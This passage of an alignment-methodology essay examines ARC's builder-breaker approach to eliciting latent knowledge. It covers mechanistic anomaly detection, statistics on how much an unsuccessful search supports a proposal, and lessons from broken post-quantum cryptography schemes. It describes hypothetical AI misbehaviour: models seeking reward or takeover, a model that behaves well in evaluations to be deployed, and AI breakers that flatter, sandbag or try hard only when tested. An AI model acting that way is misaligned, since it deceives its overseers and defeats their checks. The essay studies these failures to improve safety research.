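If the agent gives hypothesis 1 a 51% chance, outcome 2 has an expected value of $0.51 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 1 = 1.51$ and outcome 1 has 1.49. An agent that maximises expected value therefore chooses outcome 2 every time, just as it would if it ignored hypothesis 2. An agent that bargained between the hypotheses would toss a coin. Turner expects something closer to bargaining, since several motives would influence each plan and many would weigh against a plan that served only one. Demski didn't see why training would produce this by default.

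Demski traced much of his dispute with Turner to the assumption that people, present AI and future AI all lie on a continuous range. Many of Turner's beliefs fit that assumption, but Demski is unwilling to make it.

Rejecting a simple method without testing it can lower the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a simple method has a 30% chance of passing a test on present systems, and a complicated alternative has a 10% chance of working. Researchers who reject the simple method untested have a 10% chance of success. If they test it first and use the alternative only when it fails, their chance is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 37\%$.

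But if a good test result carries over to more capable systems only half the time, the chance falls to 22%. That is still better than 10%, but the developers now also have a 15% chance of trusting a method that will fail. Whether the test was worth running depends on how much worse that mistake is than having no method.

In Christiano's reading, later evidence has so far favoured the breaker. He writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that developers who train against bad behaviour could get models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. He thinks the last few years have made this look more likely. He adds that no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government.

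Demski was unwilling to assume this continuity, but here it supports a pessimistic forecast. Treating bad and good behaviour as unequal evidence may partly settle the dispute. If present systems already misbehave, developers need a reason to expect that more capable ones will stop. Good behaviour in present systems is weaker evidence about later ones, so an experiment can confirm a breaker's story more convincingly than it can refute one. None of this tests Turner's conjecture directly, and Christiano himself says it isn't clear that more of the current training would make models seek reward robustly.

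### When every proposal gets the same verdict

The worst-case verdict is no more useful for ranking methods already in use than it was for ranking the SmartVault proposals. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. These methods include adjusting the situations in which a model trains, training it on documents about the intended behaviour, and having another AI system monitor it.

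He can describe plausible cases in which all of them fail, so they all lose under ARC's rules. Yet he estimates a 70–80% chance that they could work in principle.

A critic in the discussion thought these odds made no sense, because existing methods don't align even existing systems. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He also thinks sound methods are fairly likely to fail because developers carry them out badly. The critic and Christiano were answering different questions, which would have been hard to see if they had said only that the methods "fail".

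The verdict also doesn't show which methods would fail together. Christiano notes that very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of the training setup. In that case, every method that relies on adjusting those details would fail, just as one good replica of the diamond would fool both the scale and the guard.

Each counterexample contains this information because it describes a cause of failure. If a team's members agree that every proposal fails but can't say which two they would combine, they have probably discarded that information. Demski's probabilistic rules help with the first difficulty, since a builder can claim that a method has a 75% chance of working and defend that number. For the second, the team has to compare the failure stories.

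Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, far below his odds for existing methods. He still considers its worst-case approach the most promising single backup, because he thinks it would probably work if existing methods fail. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

### Words that nobody has defined

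The missing definition of what it means for a model to know something became a bigger problem when ARC began to build a solution.

In its later research, ARC looks for heuristic explanations, mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. People wouldn't be able to read them, but a computer could find them during training and use them to check the network. David Matolcsi, who worked on this at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes the difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

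His greatest concern is what such an explanation is allowed to assume. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" for a reason that lies in American politics rather than in the network. The explanation has to assume, as a plain fact about the training data, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity. But if the explanation could also assume that "the model behaves nicely when asked", it would be useless for detecting deception.

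An algorithm can also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An algorithm rewarded for connecting them might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything dangerous.

ARC usually answered that the explanation needs to know only as much as the model knows. It gave much the same answer when Matolcsi asked how an explanation could cover a model that relies on a Python interpreter or the internet. He never understood how to turn this answer into something researchers could calculate. At the time, ARC was studying a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list, and it makes no sense to ask what such a network knows.

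It is a warning sign when a builder answers several unrelated objections with the same undefined phrase. The breaker should then ask for a case in which the phrase clearly implies a conclusion the builder might not like.

Builders can respond by replacing the phrase with a quantity. In 2026, an ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that ARC had stopped treating some facts about a network's own computation as inexplicable, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If ARC accepted that rule without explanation, it would be hard to say why it shouldn't accept "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and take only facts about outside data as given, preferring the simplest facts that suffice.

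Christiano applies the same idea to motives. In games where a chess program had stopped trying to win, ARC's method would estimate a lower chance of winning, because a correct explanation has to include whatever effect trying has. The method would never report the change in motive itself. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That estimate should rise sharply when a model tries to take over.

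It wouldn't jump if the model took over in a way that no investigation could reveal. Christiano acknowledges this problem, which is the same one as the undetectable theft in the SmartVault example. Replacing "knows" with a prediction about what people would observe makes the ordinary cases precise but leaves out the case that ELK was about. He thinks that good answers about thorough investigations would still achieve most of what ARC wants, and that some philosophical work on the causes behind observations will remain.

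### A breaker can only tell stories that come to mind

Some of Matolcsi's obstacles are counterexamples that emerged only when somebody asked how the details of ARC's plan would work. One concerns explanations that rely on goals, which people often use. A shopper who doesn't know where the food comes from still expects to find it on the shelves, because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there.

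An explanation of the SmartVault could use the same shortcut. If the AI system is competent and its goal is to make the camera show a diamond, the camera will show a diamond. This explanation is correct whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture, so we can't use it to tell which one happened.

Another ARC researcher initially hoped that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would be useful even without solving the problem of empirical regularities. When Matolcsi asked for an example of such a use, the researcher discussed it with others and conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

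A breaker's imagination can also make one familiar story seem too important. Turner complained that the argument about reward-seeking favours a single hypothesis, although the first updates could strengthen an enormous range of other motives. ARC's advice to look for models that deliberately minimise the loss may add to this problem. The advice helps breakers find counterexamples quickly, but fifty counterexamples of that type could all rest on the same idea.

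*Returning to ARC* includes a different story. Christiano describes present systems as obsessively focused on their immediate task. Suppose training happens to push one towards an ambitious long-term goal, and it wants above all to be widely deployed. It would behave well in every evaluation, so further training would reinforce the change. Developers who checked only for reward-seeking would think the system had become more aligned.

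Researchers should suspect this problem if a newcomer quickly finds a new kind of failure, or if all their failure stories follow the same pattern. The best remedy is to have other people look for counterexamples, including unfriendly critics, though even a varied search can miss failures. ARC did this with its contest, and it also supported Matolcsi in writing posts mostly about why he thought its plans would fail.

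### Solving a part that may not fit

ELK is only part of the alignment problem, so even a perfect solution to it might not lead to a safe system. Demski lists other parts that researchers have worked on, such as giving AI systems the right values and preventing them from exploiting flaws in their rewards. No specific plan combines all of these, so someone who works on one part can't be confident that it will contribute to a successful plan. A commenter added that nobody had found a lasting way to divide alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately, as workers do in much of the economy.

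Nate Soares of MIRI made a more specific objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). In his view, the hard part comes when an AI system's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He calls this the sharp left turn and expects it to break many of the safety properties developers had already established. ELK's reporter, for example, might stop working just as the system's abilities suddenly increase. Soares thinks most current research neglects this problem.

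Christiano replied that a productive researcher identifies the hardest concrete difficulties anyone can understand and tries to solve them, while acknowledging that others will appear. He said that if Soares meant a predictor might gain knowledge in ways other than gradient descent, the reporter would have to keep up with those too, which might make ELK hard. Beyond that, he found the objection too vague to help. He admitted that Soares could fairly say the same about ARC's hopes for solving ELK.

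Christiano and Soares both have a point. Under the rules of the game, a breaker should be able to fill in the details of a story, and Christiano thought Soares hadn't done so. But those rules favour problems that people can already describe. If nobody can yet describe the decisive problem concretely, the players will keep solving other problems.

Researchers can check for this by asking what the rest of the plan has to provide. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does so for ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The plan needs ways to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal structure, detect structure as training adds it, and handle real-world data. It also needs a precise definition of the behaviour to reward, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. The definition has to distinguish an AI system that makes the world good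 from one that makes its user think the world is good, and he expects that nobody will be able to test solutions for years.

This is also why Demski advises starting with the whole alignment problem. The resulting plans may be extremely vague, as he says of the two he sketches, but even a vague plan can show what a solution to one part would have to look like.

### What became of ARC's forecasts

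ARC's history is the longest available test of the method. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard. Christiano gave more cautious estimates: a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible at all, and a 25% chance that a year's progress would greatly change the picture.

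By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a solution nor a case that defeated every strategy, but it had a new plan. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps:

1. Define an explanation precisely, using heuristic arguments, which make a conclusion probable without proving it.
2. Find specific enough explanations for the important things a model does.
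3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of the explanation.

Researchers call the third step mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one. If the predictor predicted an image of a diamond for some other reason, such as a faked picture, the check would raise an alarm. The developers wouldn't need to train a reporter to report the difference.

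ARC considered all three steps very difficult. It had some intuition for why the first and third should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. It named the second as the main technical risk.

The two steps that had seemed more promising have since become lower priorities for ARC. According to Matolcsi, attempts to create a formal language for heuristic arguments had made little progress by 2025, and ARC had shifted its focus to other work. In 2026, Winer reported the same about anomaly detection. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

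People who knew the research well drew different conclusions from it. Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but his own estimate was much lower. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had spent about three months at ARC and had been a vocal critic of its agenda, partly withdrew his criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025).

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a narrower goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as more concrete than the center's earlier goals. Researchers usually learn how a network behaves by running it on random inputs. ARC wants to do at least as well by analysing the network's parameters, with the same amount of computation. Random tests can easily miss a very rare failure, as in MIRI's example of the one-kilobyte program, but a good estimate from the parameters might reveal the danger without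 anyone finding an example of the failure.

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. Winer admits that the word has no clear definition, but he gives a rule: never assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. His example is to estimate how the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ divide between those with an even number of prime factors, which score $+1$, and those with an odd number, which score $-1$. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 540 even and 460 odd. The total score is 80, so there are two estimates of the average:

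$$\text{sampling: } \frac{80}{1{,}000} = 0.08 \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{80}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000007$$

The sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two kinds should balance, and is adjusted only for the numbers that somebody has checked. If that argument were wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC hopes that somebody could then find a better argument and correct the estimate.

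ARC now has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random parameters. Trained networks are harder, because training adds structure that the algorithm must account for. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. He describes its research as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and he thinks this bet is very likely to succeed. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives that less than even odds. He says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

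### A weak method or a hard problem?

The missed forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. An event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times out of four, so Christiano's estimate was compatible with the outcome. The hope of significant progress by the end of 2022 is harder to score, because "significant" is vague and a clear sense of the difficulty would also have counted.

The method was supposed to produce a useful result even if ELK had no solution. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find either a strategy that works on paper or a test case that defeats every strategy they could think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible, but nearly five years later ARC has found neither.

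Suppose a productive method had a 60% chance of reaching one of those results by now, and an unproductive one had a 10% chance. Somebody who began with no opinion about the method should now believe that it is unproductive with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 69\%$$

The numbers are invented, and the calculation is probably too harsh, since ARC spent most of those years on explanations and estimates rather than more rounds of the original game. The calculation also can't distinguish a weak method from a hard problem, because any method might have only a 10% chance of solving a hard enough problem. Nobody has solved ELK another way, and experimenters have run into the same problem of lacking a definition of knowledge.

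One of the original arguments for the method was that a worst-case solution might be easier to find than one that works in practice. ARC's history counts most clearly against this argument. Christiano has moved somewhat towards Turner's view. He now thinks he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, when he first wrote about aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning. He believes the large majority of alignment work should go towards such understanding, and a little towards fundamentally new methods.

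This history is much weaker evidence against using counterexamples to reject proposals. ARC's slow progress since 2021 doesn't make training on easy questions any safer, and counterexamples have continued to improve ARC's plans. For example, if the structure in a network's parameters could be as thoroughly hidden as it is in the scrambled circuits of the backdoor game, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it appears.

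ARC has also made its claims easier to refute. In 2025, if its researchers had failed to explain a behaviour, they could have called it an empirical regularity. The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2026 ruled out that excuse for networks whose inputs and environment are fully specified. If ARC can't explain those networks, it will have to admit that the approach has failed.

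## When to stop searching and what to report

A breaker may search for a long time and find nothing. In *My research methodology*, the best evidence Christiano hopes to have for a finished proposal is a persuasive case for it and several years of people looking for a believable way it could fail without finding one. How much that search supports the proposal depends on how likely the proposal was to have a fatal flaw in the first place and how good the breakers are at finding such flaws.

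### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the proposal has a fatal flaw. Let $q$ be the probability that the search would find the flaw if there is one. If the breakers find nothing, the probability that the proposal is flawed anyway is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + 1 - p}$$

The numerator is the chance that there is a flaw and the breakers miss it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no flaw.

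For a new ELK proposal, $p$ should be high. ARC's breaker had a counterexample to the original strategy and to all eight repairs, though some of the counterexamples were doubtful. One might therefore set $p$ at 90% for the next repair. If the breakers would find 80% of flaws but find none in this repair, the chance that it is flawed is still about 64%. If they would find 95%, the chance is about 31%.

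| Chance of a flaw before the search | After a search with $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 80% | $q$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

A proposal reported with "We found no counterexample" can still have an 82% chance of a flaw, or only a 1% chance. To lower the chance from 90% to 1%, the breakers would need a probability $q$ of about 99.9% of finding a flaw if one exists.

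How long the breakers search is a poor guide to $q$, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of all fatal flaws are easy to find, with a 20% chance of discovery each month, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. After two years, the breakers would almost certainly have found an easy flaw but would have had only a 21% chance of finding a hard one, so $q$ is about 60%. Two more years raise it to only 69%. Someone who initially put the chance of a fatal flaw at 90% would lower it to 78% after the first two years and 74% after four. The breakers have good reason to stop after two years because searching longer would change that estimate little, even though a fatal flaw is still likely.

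### Breakers who miss the same things

A second breaker helps most if the two tend to miss different flaws. Two breakers who each find 80% of flaws, and whose misses are unrelated, will together find 96%. If neither finds anything, a 90% initial probability that the proposal is flawed falls to about 26%.

But perhaps both breakers learned about alignment from the same few authors, and 15% of flaws are of a kind that neither would think of. Each can still find 80% of all flaws, but together they find just under 85%, so if neither finds a flaw, there is still a 58% chance that one exists. Adding a hundred more breakers with the same gap in their knowledge could not bring that chance below 57%.

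A builder who can add one more breaker should therefore prefer someone with a different background, even if that person is less skilled. For example, a newcomer who finds only 30% of flaws, but finds the unfamiliar kind as often as any other, would raise $q$ from about 85% to 89%. Another expert like the first two would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

### Estimating what the breakers missed

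Breakers can't observe their own $q$, because they don't know what they have missed. Software testers have the same problem with bugs, and two of their methods could work for alignment proposals.

One way to estimate $q$ is to plant known flaws. Somebody outside the search prepares versions of the proposal with, say, 20 planted flaws and doesn't tell the breakers where they are. If the breakers find 16, their $q$ is about 80%. If they also find eight flaws that nobody planted, those are probably about 80% of the real ones, so there would be about ten real flaws in total, with two still to find.

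Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate. Breakers who find 16 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. With $p$ at 90%, the chance of a remaining flaw after an unsuccessful search could be from about a third to 80%.

The planted flaws also need to resemble real ones. Unpublished counterexamples and real mistakes would be good sources. For example, a reviewer who hadn't heard of the correction could try to find the faulty definition of stability in the early version of the prover-estimator paper. But someone has already thought of every planted flaw, so these flaws are probably easier to find, on average, than those nobody has noticed, and the test will tend to overestimate $q$.

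The other method compares two breakers who work separately. (Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.) If the first breaker finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10 and they have 6 in common, then the second has found half of the first one's flaws. If the second breaker is equally good at finding all the others, those 10 flaws are half of the total:

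$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they have found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If there were ten more flaws that neither breaker could find, their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but 14 flaws would remain instead of 4. The estimate is also too low if both breakers go for the most obvious flaws. With 9 flaws in common instead of 6, it would be about 13, the number they had already found, and they might wrongly conclude that they were finished. The estimate is too high if the breakers are specialists who examine different parts of the proposal, because their lists would overlap very little even if together they had found nearly everything.

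Somebody also has to decide when two stories describe the same flaw. Demski treats an AI system that seizes its reward signal and a reporter that copies human beliefs as one counterexample, but a stricter reader might count two. The decision changes all three numbers in the formula, so a third person should make it without knowing which answer the builder prefers.

An estimate of four unseen flaws is a strong reason to keep searching, since one is enough to defeat a proposal. Even an estimate of half a flaw would mean roughly a 40% chance that at least one remains, if the flaws occur independently. Once the builder repairs the 16 known flaws, the breakers need to search the revised proposal again, because a repair can introduce new flaws.

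### How long cryptographic schemes survive

Cryptographers have been breaking each other's schemes and publishing the results for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, they can't guarantee that a scheme is unconditionally secure, so they gain confidence from how much time has passed and how many people have tried to break it. Christiano hopes to have much the same evidence for an alignment algorithm.

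Christiano compared his method to the early years of modern cryptography. Wei Dai said this comparison had made him much more pessimistic, and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano wasn't sure, but said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

Christiano expected most failures to be less subtle than that. A security proof covers only the attacks in its mathematical model. He thought that, for almost any practical system with such a proof, a layperson with some theoretical background could quickly describe possible attacks outside the model. He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that people already knew of an important weakness in the security model. If he is right, a careful list of what each proof assumes would expose many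 of the problems, and the main difficulty is that people don't care enough about security to fix them.

SIDH, an encryption scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, failed in a subtle and surprising way. In SIDH, two people agree on a secret key by each taking a secret walk through an enormous network whose points are mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Each person publishes the end point of their walk, along with extra information that the other needs to calculate the key.

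On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE, a system that uses SIDH, to the fourth round of its competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers. On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the secret key. The first attack program took 62 minutes to break the smallest version of SIKE, and a later one took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

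In a talk about the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed other researchers' earlier attacks on unusual settings of the scheme and on people who reused their keys. The best general attack before theirs needed around $\sqrt[4]{p}$ steps on an ordinary computer, where $p$ is now a large prime number. The smallest version of SIKE uses a 434-bit prime, so that attack would have taken roughly $2^{108}$ steps, or more than $10^{32}$.

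Decru was trying to extend SIDH to improve another kind of cryptography. When that failed, he realised that his approach might work as an attack on SIDH. He and Castryck then came across a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed SIDH. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that the attack followed within a day or two. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the mathematical surfaces that the attack uses, said "Shame on me" for not thinking of it.

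The attack on SIDH took only a couple of days once somebody had the right idea, and more years of work with the old approaches might have added very little. A list of assumptions could at least have shown people where to look. SIDH needed the secret walks to be hard to retrace and the extra information to be useless to an attacker. The second assumption was false. Writing it down wouldn't have shown that, but it might have encouraged more people to attack it.

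We can't tell from one surprise how often surprises happen. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) therefore followed all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017. He counted a scheme as broken only if a published attack made its smallest version easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and he counted unclear cases as unbroken.

Attackers broke 20 of the 69 schemes during the first round, which ended in January 2019. Bernstein (2023) reported when he announced the paper that 48% of all the schemes had been broken by November 2023, including 25% of those that had survived the first round.

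The formula for unsuccessful searches fits these figures quite well. The first round found flaws in 20 of 69 schemes, or 29%, so if $p$ is 48%, $q$ was about $0.29 / 0.48 \approx 60\%$. The formula then gives a 27% chance that a scheme that survived the first round was flawed, close to the 25% that Bernstein found. He warns that undiscovered attacks could break many more of the schemes, so the real $q$ may have been lower.

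Expert judgement didn't obviously help. By November 2023, attackers had broken 36% of the schemes that NIST selected for the second round, a higher share than of all the schemes that survived the first round. Attackers may have concentrated on the schemes NIST selected and found more flaws in them as a result. Bernstein points out that any selection process that skips broken schemes has a perfect record at the moment of selection. A list of alignment proposals with no known counterexample would also have a perfect record on the day somebody compiled it.

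Bernstein discusses two works that bear on whether cryptographic schemes with security proofs fail less often than schemes that have only survived attacks. One recommends choosing schemes with proofs but supports this only with anecdotes. The other describes many failures of "provably secure" schemes without counting the failures of other schemes. Neither compares the two failure rates, so we can't yet use the cryptographic record to judge how much a written argument from assumptions adds to an unsuccessful search for counterexamples.

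A scheme with a sound specification can also fail in use. Bernstein says on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that security failures often come from software problems that nobody can see in the specification. He recommends keeping the older kind of encryption and adding the new kind to it. Developers who adopt an unbroken alignment proposal could likewise keep their existing safeguards.

These numbers probably make a failed search look more informative than it would be in alignment. NIST gave attackers a numerical target, though it could be hard to work out whether a complicated attack met it. An alignment breaker has no such target and has to argue that a story is plausible. Christiano, however, doubted that the two fields behave alike, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about defeating an existing one.

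### AI systems as breakers

AI systems could search for counterexamples far more cheaply than people can. Carlsmith, writing about automating alignment research, explains why it would be hard to tell whether the systems were searching well.

Research that improves a number, such as a model's score on a test, is the easiest kind to evaluate. Other research produces predictions that experiments can check or mathematics that people can verify. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include threat models, safety cases, and critiques of alignment approaches that nobody can test yet. He considers people's record at judging such work fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy, politics and predictions about the future tend to persist.

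An AI system might get good ratings without being a good breaker. It might have learned to flatter the builder by saying the proposal is sound, or it might write failure stories that sound impressive but that nobody knows how to judge. If it was secretly pursuing its own goals, it could deliberately do poor work and withhold its best counterexamples.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. When an AI system acting as a breaker describes a counterexample, people can evaluate the counterexample itself, whether or not they trust the system. When it reports that it found none, they have to evaluate the process, which means knowing how good the system is at finding flaws.

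Planted flaws are one way to measure $q$, provided the system doesn't recognise the test. If a system tried hard only when it suspected a test, it would find most of the planted flaws but few of the real ones, and its measured $q$ would be far too high.

Checking the stories could also take up most of the time an AI breaker saves. If it produces 1,000 stories, ten of which are real counterexamples, and a person needs half an hour to judge each story, finding the ten takes 500 hours. Errors in proofs are much quicker to check, sometimes by computer, so AI breakers will probably be most useful at first for proposals that someone has already formalised. Carlsmith likewise expects automation to succeed first where experiments or formal methods can check the results. Researchers could then use that work to improve their methods for evaluating conceptual research.

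Running many copies of one model adds little independence because the copies have learned the same things and are likely to miss the same flaws, like the hundred extra breakers who could never find the last 15%. Even models from different companies may miss many of the same flaws if they learned from similar text. Researchers could test this by asking two models to find the same planted flaws and comparing which ones each model misses.

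Carlsmith also gives some reasons for optimism. He thought the leading AI systems of 2025 were already decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and found them useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Conceptual work also doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. But these are arguments and personal impressions. Carlsmith doesn't measure what share of the real flaws in alignment proposals an AI breaker finds, which a builder needs to know before relying on one.

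### When to move on

Bernstein criticises a model of cryptography in which attackers can break every scheme if they search for long enough. Any broken scheme seems to confirm the model, and any unbroken one can be explained by too little searching, so it's unclear what the model predicts. A breaker who responds to every unbroken proposal by saying that nobody has searched for long enough makes the same mistake. The players need to agree beforehand on when they will stop searching.

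A reasonable rule is to stop when another month of searching would change the probability of a flaw less than a month of other work would. That point might come quite early if the breakers have run out of ideas. The next month could then go to new breakers, to experiments, or to proving one of the assumptions.

Christiano's next step would be to build the thing. If he has a precise algorithm and still can't tell a failure story, he wants to implement it and see how it works. In reply to Dai, he described what he would want before anyone used it where a failure could be catastrophic:

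- proofs of whatever key properties people can prove
- demonstrations of how the system could fail if an important claim were wrong
- tests on inputs that people have chosen to make it misbehave
- separate experiments on the main claims, and on other claims that rest on similar arguments
- measurements of how its behaviour changes with scale
- training runs that people have made as bad as possible without violating the safety argument

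The last item is a way to look for holes in the argument by experiment. If the argument is that a model will be safe whenever five assumptions hold, the developers can keep all five true and make everything else about the training worse. If the model misbehaves, the argument has a hole, even if no breaker could have imagined the case.

### What to report

When the search stops, other people have to decide how far to trust the result. They need the assumptions and the history of the search, which could fit on one page. The right-hand column of this table shows part of what that page might contain for prover-estimator debate.

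| Entry | What to write down | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure criterion | The result that counts as a failure, and the cost limit | A dishonest prover does as well as an honest one against an estimator of comparable size |
| Stories tried | Every case the breakers worked out, including those that collapsed and those still open | An argument with a flaw that neither debater can find (answered); systematic mistakes by the judge (open); information hidden in the wording (open) |
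| Repairs made | Each change, with the story or error that forced it | An estimator who gives probabilities, because of the hidden flaw; a new definition of stability, because the first theorem was wrong |
| Stories excluded by assumption | The story and the assumption that excludes it | An honest prover with only fragile arguments; the assumption is that a stable argument exists |
| Remaining assumptions | Everything else the argument needs and nobody has verified, with probabilities where possible | Training finds a good enough estimator and settles into the right equilibrium |
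| Effort and independence | Who searched, for how long, what they had in common, and how they did on planted flaws | Three of the current authors found the error in the first theorem; the page should add the hours spent and any outside breakers |

The fourth entry connects the two methods by pairing each assumption with a concrete case that shows what will happen if the assumption is false, so an experimenter knows what to look for. The fifth entry has no such cases yet, so the next breaker can start there.

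The last entry should give the evidence about $q$ and leave $p$ to the reader, so that readers who disagree about $p$ can use the same entry. An author might write that two breakers from other organisations each spent 200 hours on the proposal, and that together they found 16 of 20 planted flaws and no others. A reader who began with a 90% chance of a fatal flaw would then put it at about 64%, while one who began at 50% would put it at about 17%.

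The page also needs a date and a version number. If the builder later changes the proposal, readers can then see which parts the breakers have never examined.
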